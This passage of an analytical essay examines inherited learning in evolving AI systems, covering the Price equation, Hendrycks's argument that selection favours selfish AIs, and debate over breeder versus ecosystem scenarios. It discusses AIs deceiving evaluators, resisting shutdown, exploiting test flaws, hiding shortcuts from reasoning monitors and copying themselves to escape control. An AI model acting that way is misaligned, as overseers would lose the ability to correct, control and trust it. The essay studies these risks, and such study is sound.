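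With only 20 runs per condition, the second result doesn't show that the advantage disappeared. The measurements of newborns are more informative because they show that inherited controllers gave a much larger head start to offspring whose bodies resembled their parents', and that selecting for novelty made such offspring rarer. Copying an AI model's weights into an identical network avoids this problem, but it returns when developers change the network's design.

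### Is it the learning that helps?

Write-back changes a population's inherited material more than inheritance without it does, and perhaps any change of that size would help, whether or not it was learned. Wu, Li and Yu (2026) tested this in *Inherited Learning in an Artificial Ecology*, using creatures on a grid that rest, harvest food or divide. Each creature has a table of how valuable each action is in each situation, and updates it as it lives. When the creature divides, part of what it has learned goes into the table its offspring inherits. Creatures can reproduce if they gather enough energy and have an empty neighbouring square, with no outside judge picking the parents.

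Wu and colleagues allowed each population 512 such updates and compared learned updates with random ones of the same size. Their strictest control changed the table for the same situations by the same amounts, but randomised which actions the change favoured. A population counted as established when it filled at least 95% of the grid in five successive checks. All 20 populations with learned updates became established, in a mean of 2,290 sweeps of the grid. Under the strictest control, 18 of 20 did. The control's mean was 7,160 sweeps when each failure was counted as the full 20,000, and about 5,700 when the two failures were left out.

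Weaker controls made inherited learning look far more important. When the researchers shuffled the updates across the whole table, only 2 of 20 populations became established, and with entirely random updates, none did. Many of these changes were wasted on situations that no creature could ever be in. Someone who ran only these comparisons might have concluded that populations could hardly become established without learned updates, but under the stricter comparison the clear benefit is speed.

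Inheritance seems to speed adaptation largely by sparing newborns from relearning. When Wu and colleagues erased newborns' preferences after the 512th update, only 6 of 20 populations became established. When they also made newborns learn four times as fast, all 20 became established, in a mean of 1,610 sweeps. Populations that learned equally fast but kept newborns' preferences took a mean of 1,210 sweeps, so inheritance made little difference to creatures that learned quickly.

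Stopping write-back early could reverse the ranking. In one setting, populations with learned updates became established in about 1,000 sweeps when write-back continued, compared with 1,890 for the random control. When write-back stopped after 1,024 updates, none of the 20 populations with learned updates became established, but 14 of the 20 controls did. The populations with learned updates bred quickly and reached the limit in about 134 sweeps, while the controls took 724. Their descendants therefore inherited only what had been learned very early. Timing may not fully explain the reversal, since gradually releasing a fixed number of equal-sized updates made the grid fuller but did not get any population established.

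### Can write-back corrupt proven information?

Hodgson warned in 2011 that writing too many acquired changes back into replicators would do harm. Replicators contain information that many generations have tested, whereas much of what happens in a single lifetime is accidental. If every lifetime rewrote the replicators, populations would respond to "the accidental and superficial, rather than the enduring", and would lose information that complex adaptations depend on.

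Wu and colleagues' results in a stable world give little support to Hodgson's warning. When write-back continued throughout, populations took 2,490 sweeps to become established if they wrote back a quarter of what they had learned, 1,490 if they wrote back half, and 930 if they wrote back everything. De Bruin and colleagues' reversing robots fit the warning better, because the direction of travel in one generation was the kind of passing circumstance Hodgson had in mind. But the sensor removed the harm without reducing write-back.

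A more direct test is to let individuals learn, and let selection favour those that learn well, but never let them pass on what they learned. Biologists call the influence of such learning on evolution the Baldwin effect, after the psychologist James Mark Baldwin. *A Fresh Look at Lamarckian Evolution and the Baldwin Effect* (Benito, Lutzeyer and Doerr, 2026) compares this approach with inherited learning and with selection alone on two kinds of network puzzle. The first is to find the largest set of points in which no two are linked. On one collection of large random networks, the average set had 42.1 points when learning was not inherited, 37.8 when it was, and 30.7 with no learning. The second is to split a network in two so as to cut as many links as possible, and there the two kinds of learning scored almost the same.

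How learning worked in each puzzle probably matters. In the first, "learning" only removed points until no two were linked. Write-back made those deletions permanent, which is close to the loss Hodgson described. In the second, learning made real improvements, and writing them back did little harm to the scores.

Benito and colleagues also proved that write-back can slow a search even when the learning works properly. Their problem is a string of n ones and zeros, divided into blocks of length k. The score rises as blocks become all ones from left to right, but within the first unfinished block, fewer ones score higher. Small improvements therefore lead to a dead end in which that block is all zeros. The expected number of rounds needed to solve the whole problem grows as follows:

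- With selection alone, as n^(k+1), because a mutation has to flip all k digits of the block at once.
- With write-back, as n^k, because learning can supply the last digit.
- With learning but no write-back, as n², whatever the block length.

Write-back is slow here because learning returns each offspring to the dead end and write-back then records that result. Without write-back, offspring that learning would return to the dead end score the same as the dead end itself, so the lineage can drift away from it one digit at a time until learning takes a descendant to the completed block. Learning takes computing time, and on a pessimistic count of that time, learning without write-back is the slowest method for blocks of two, ties for blocks of three and is the fastest for longer blocks.

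These results appear to conflict with Luo and colleagues', since their robots without write-back were also selected on what they had learned, yet did worse than those with it. Relearning was easier in the network puzzles, which probably explains much of the difference. Each offspring there could run its learning procedure to the end, so it lost little by starting without its parent's results. The robots had only 280 trials, so a good start helped them a lot. Training a large AI model from scratch takes a great deal of time and computing, so it resembles the robots' case much more closely.

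None of the experiments tests Hodgson's claim about complexity, which concerns what accurate copying can build up over very long periods. The robots evolved for at most 100 generations, and the researchers capped the size of their designs. Hodgson's argument also assumes that new information replaces the old. Software developers can avoid that by keeping earlier versions, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did with its archive.

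## Whether natural selection still shapes AI when learning is inherited

In Lo and Zhao's model, selection slowly corrects the mistakes of a faulty evaluator. Other writers expect the opposite, that selection among AI systems will spread traits developers never wanted and training will have to correct them. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) makes the best-known argument for this view. Its premises are that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour.

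### Hendrycks's argument

The case for the first premise is that AI systems meet the usual conditions for natural selection. They vary, because companies, armies and private users want different things from them. New systems resemble earlier ones, because developers copy and modify existing models or reuse their designs and training data. Some systems also spread more than others, because people adopt the cheaper and more accurate ones and competitors imitate the ones that sell.

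For the second premise, Hendrycks defines selfishness as behaviour that spreads an AI's own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the AI intends anything. Suppose one company tells its AI agent never to break the law, and a rival tells its agent not to get caught. The rival's agent has more options, so it will sometimes earn more, and other companies will copy it. An AI that only seems useful can spread as well as a useful one, and AIs that are hard to switch off will tend to outlast those that are easy to switch off. Hendrycks concludes that the most influential AIs will probably be selfish even if some developers build altruistic ones.

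None of this requires random mutation. Hendrycks expects AIs to design their successors, and to change their own strategies and keep the ones that work best. His argument therefore includes inherited learning as one of the ways new systems come to resemble old ones. But an appendix gives a more exact version of the conditions, taken from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. It requires that variation be retained "without developmental bias", meaning that offspring may differ from their parents but not systematically in one direction, whereas training is meant to push models in one direction.

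This doesn't refute Hendrycks, because the appendix presents the conditions as sufficient for evolution by natural selection, not necessary. Selection can still operate when inheritance is biased, but a favoured trait is no longer guaranteed to spread. If fast antelope left more calves, but every calf grew up slower than its parents, the herd might not get faster.

### Selection and transmission in one equation

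Hendrycks cites the Price equation as support for applying Darwin's ideas outside biology. It also shows how to weigh selection against training. For a population of AI models, it can be written as

change in z̄ = Cov(w, z) + E[w(z′ − z)]

Here z is the value of some trait in each model, z̄ is the population's average for that trait, w is the number of copies a model leaves divided by the average number, and z′ is the average value of the trait in those copies. Cov is covariance, and E is an average over the parent models.

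The first term is selection. It is positive if models with more of the trait leave more copies, negative if they leave fewer, and zero if the trait makes no difference. The second term is transmission, the average difference between the copies and their parents, with more weight on parents that leave more copies. In biology this term mostly reflects mutation. For AI models it also includes everything that training changes between generations.

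Suppose two models are equally common, and A misleads its users in 10% of conversations and B in 20%. The average is 15%. Users prefer B's answers, so B leaves six copies for every four that A leaves, which raises the average to 16%. The selection term is one percentage point. The developers then retrain all the copies and halve both rates, lowering the average to 8%. The transmission term is minus eight percentage points, so deception becomes rarer even though selection favoured it.

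Another invented example shows what happens over many generations. Let selection add 0.02 to the average level of an unwanted trait in each generation, and let training then remove a fraction λ of the total. The trait stops changing when the amount training removes equals the amount selection adds, which happens at

z̄ = 0.02(1 − λ)/λ

If λ is 0.10, the trait settles at 0.18, because selection raises it to 0.20 each generation and training removes a tenth of that. If λ is 0.50, it settles at 0.02. Better training makes the trait rarer, but as long as selection keeps adding to it, the trait can reach zero only if training removes all of it.

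Training can also strengthen a harmful trait. Suppose it rewards the trait by mistake and closes a tenth of the gap between the trait's current level and 1 in each generation. Starting from zero, the trait would reach about 0.65 after ten generations without selection, and about 0.77 with selection adding 0.02 each generation, so most of the harm in this example comes from training.

The constant 0.02 holds only if something keeps producing differences between models. Training that all models share can remove those differences. Retraining A and B, for example, narrowed the gap between them from ten points to five, which leaves less variation for selection to act on in the next round. If every model had exactly the same level of the trait, the selection term would be zero no matter how fiercely companies competed. The shared training would then determine how the trait changed, as with Lo and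 Zhao's faulty evaluator.

The equation also reveals a weak step in Hendrycks's argument, the expectation that evolutionary pressure will be intense if AIs adapt rapidly. When models adapt rapidly by learning, the change appears in the transmission term, and it may oppose selection as easily as reinforce it.

### When AIs design their descendants

The Price equation describes one generation at a time and does not predict later generations. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models the longer run. In this model, each AI is a program on an endlessly branching tree, with branches to the programs it might design, each with some probability. A program can differ completely from its parent, and no lineage ever returns to an earlier program. Genetic mutations, by contrast, are small and roughly reversible. Humans cannot control what the programs design, but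 they do control each program's fitness, which is the amount of computing its descendants receive.

A program's long-run success depends on the fitness of the descendants it designs as well as its own. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 but designs only descendants with a fitness of 1, while program B has a fitness of 1 and designs descendants with a fitness of 2. After one generation, A's lineage is three times as large as B's. After two, the sizes are 3 and 2, and after three they are 3 and 4. B's lineage keeps doubling every generation while A's stays the same size.

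Harris calls the long-run growth factor per generation the lineage exponent, which is 1 for A and 2 for B. It is the geometric mean over time of the average fitness of a program's descendants in each generation. A descendant's lineage exponent cannot exceed its ancestor's, because the ancestor's lineage includes the descendant's. When all these exponents exist, lineages whose exponent is below that of the original program eventually shrink to a negligible share of the population.

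With exact copying, mean fitness rises each generation by the variance in fitness divided by the mean. If half of a population has a fitness of 1 and half has a fitness of 3, the mean rises from 2 to 2.5 in one generation. But when programs design their descendants, the transmission term can cancel this gain. In Harris's simplest example, every program designs exactly one successor. If each successor is worse than the last, fitness can fall to zero, because there is never an alternative to select.

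Harris then assumes that every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a locked copy of itself, which can only produce more identical copies. A good program is then never lost, even if everything it designs is bad. Harris proves that if fitness has an upper limit, the population's average fitness converges to the highest level that any program can reach or approach. Under a weaker assumption, that each program has a fixed chance of producing something at least as fit as itself, long-run growth has a lower bound but average fitness can keep fluctuating.

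If fitness has an upper limit, locked copies eventually make up almost the whole population. The guarantee therefore comes from ordinary selection among exact copies, after most of the population has stopped redesigning itself. If fitness has no upper limit, the guarantee fails. A new program can be so successful that its descendants outnumber all the earlier locked copies, and most of those descendants may be useless.

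To study deception, Harris defines a program's fitness as its usefulness plus what it gains by misleading the people who judge it. With locked copies and an upper limit, both parts rise to their maximum. A program that scores 7 for usefulness and 2 for deception will outgrow one that scores 8 and 0, although it is less useful. Harris assumes that some programs can come close to both maxima at once. The result would not follow if deceptive programs were always less useful, or if developers reliably cut off their computing power.

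Harris suggests allocating computing by automated tests instead of human judgement, which would remove the reward for fooling people. Programs could still exploit flaws in the tests, as one of the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents did. Programs in the model also cannot combine their code, communicate or respond to what humans do, all of which matter in practice. Developers today have considerable influence over what the next AI system is like as well as how much computing it gets, so the model fits the present less well than a future in which AIs do most of the designing.

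### Breeders and ecosystems

Harris assumes that humans decide which programs get to multiply. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich argue that what evolves depends on this. They accept that AI development meets the minimal conditions for natural selection, and would do so even if guided searches supplied all the variation. But they argue that selfishness is typical of blind selection, in which no one chooses who reproduces. Dogs have evolved too, and many breeds are meek and obedient because people killed aggressive dogs or stopped them from breeding. Boudry and Friederich call AI systems domesticated in the same sense, since humans control their reproduction. They add that this doesn't make the systems safe, because people also breed fighting dogs.

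Hendrycks had anticipated this objection. Companies choose which AIs to build, but competition limits their choices, and companies that select for anything other than competitiveness may lose to those that don't. On this view, the distinction between artificial and natural selection is of little use. Boudry and Friederich answer with the history of aviation, where competition made flying safer because passengers, regulators and courts punished unsafe airlines. This is a fair reply to the claim that competition always erodes safety, but successful deception by an AI is easier to miss than a plane crash, and therefore harder to punish.

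In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper on AI evolution in *PNAS*. Its abstract, which appears in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, distinguishes breeder scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. In an ecosystem scenario, what gets copied depends on how well it spreads. An early example is the digital world Tierra, where programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time, and parasites emerged.

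Müller, Steels and Szathmáry regard inherited learning as a reason for alarm. According to a statement from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, evolvable AI could inherit acquired traits and improve by design, without waiting for useful mutations. Steels called the potential speed "deeply alarming". But speed is dangerous mainly in the ecosystem scenario. In a breeder scenario, developers can use the same write-back to remove a bad trait quickly, as happens with a high λ in the example above.

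Boudry published a comment on the paper in *PNAS* in July 2026 and expanded on its arguments in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* The comment agrees that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous but argues that the paper overstates how close it is. The Darwin Gödel Machine is a good test case because Müller, Steels and Szathmáry describe it as edging closer to an ecosystem. Boudry points out that humans chose the programming tests that determined which agents had offspring. That seems right. The agents inherited what their parents had worked out but had no control over which of them the system kept.

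The paper also objects that farmers bred animals for traits like milk and fur, which hardly affect how easy the animals are to control, whereas developers breed AIs for intelligence. Boudry replies that chess computers became far better than any human player without becoming harder to control. This comparison is of limited use because a chess computer can only choose moves in a game, while developers give AI agents access to software, money and other machines.

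Anyone can also copy and modify many of the models, so no single breeder is in charge. Even if the original developer selects for obedience, a platform may select for whatever keeps users engaged, and criminals may select for the ability to attack. Boudry answers that thousands of farmers bred medieval crops without a central plan, and that breeders with different tastes make it less likely that all AIs will evolve in the same direction. He compares an AI selected for addictiveness to a cigarette, a harmful product of human intentions. Those intentions are a good reason not to call the process blind, but they don't stop the addictive trait from spreading.

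### What breeders can see

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that human-controlled breeding can go wrong too. As AI systems become more complex, their breeders will have to judge them by their behaviour, and tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. If a model fails disastrously once in a million tasks, for example, a test of 10,000 tasks has only about a 1% chance of catching a failure. Müller and colleagues add that deception would give AIs leverage over humans, which could help them escape control. They also cite reports that AI systems have already copied themselves in experiments.

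Boudry replied in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders have nearly always worked this way. For thousands of years, people bred dogs for visible traits without knowing anything about the genes behind them. But dogs did not understand what their breeders were looking for. Boudry and Friederich accept that an AI that did understand could hide its motives, but they object that it would already have to be selfish, so the deception cannot explain where the selfishness came from.

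The two sides also disagree about what counts as deception. Boudry considers a trait deceptive in the biological sense only if deceiving others helps it spread, as with a moth's misleading wing pattern. A language model gains no extra copies by misleading a user, and Boudry thinks a model that does so is only imitating the human text it learned from. Müller and colleagues consider deception dangerous whether it evolved or came from training.

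The Price equation supports Müller and colleagues on this point. A training run can introduce deception through the transmission term, and every copy of the weights then inherits it, so deception does not have to build up through many rounds of competition. Boudry and Friederich would not call this natural selection, but they acknowledge that a catastrophe of this kind would be just as bad if something else caused it.

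### What decides which systems are copied

Boudry thinks AI developers already select against deception. When a model appears to deceive people, developers retrain it and try to remove the behaviour from later releases. Boudry also cites a post by Will Rinehart, who argues that competition to release new models has given companies strong reasons to build better tools for making models behave as intended. But a company can only select against deception it detects. Hendrycks warns that people who reward an AI for telling the truth are in practice rewarding it for saying what they believe, so an AI that knows more than they do may learn to tell them what they expect to hear.

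Retraining could also hide a problem instead of removing it. If a developer penalises a model whenever its written reasoning mentions taking a shortcut, the model might take fewer shortcuts, or it might take just as many and stop mentioning them. Anyone who read only its reasoning could not tell which. Müller and colleagues' worry about breeders who see only behaviour would apply here. But the concealment could increase without any model outcompeting another, so natural selection would not be the cause.

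Whether natural selection still shapes AI depends mainly on what decides which systems are copied. If developers can detect a harmful trait and will stop copying models that have it, even profitable ones, inherited learning mostly helps them. Hendrycks doubts that competition will leave developers free to stop copying profitable models, and Müller and colleagues doubt that developers will always detect the trait. If AIs can copy themselves, neither question matters much, because developers' decisions no longer determine which systems spread.

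Inherited learning would then help the AIs evade control. Imperfect attempts to eliminate them would favour the ones that escaped, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria, and an AI that learned how to escape could pass the method on directly. Boudry expects an arms race without a permanent winner, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software. But most computer viruses do not vary as they copy themselves, as Boudry and Friederich themselves acknowledge, so the history of viruses is weak evidence about programs that learn.

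In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) propose a practical way to tell the two scenarios apart. Regulators would check whether an AI system can create new instances of itself, whether its memories or code persist in them, whether it can produce variation, what selection pressures it faces, and what outside resources, such as cloud computing, it can access. If an agent saves its lessons in a file but only its developer can copy the agent, its learning is inherited but it is still in a breeder scenario. If it could also rent a server and start a copy of itself with the same file, the developer would no longer be the only one deciding how many copies there are.
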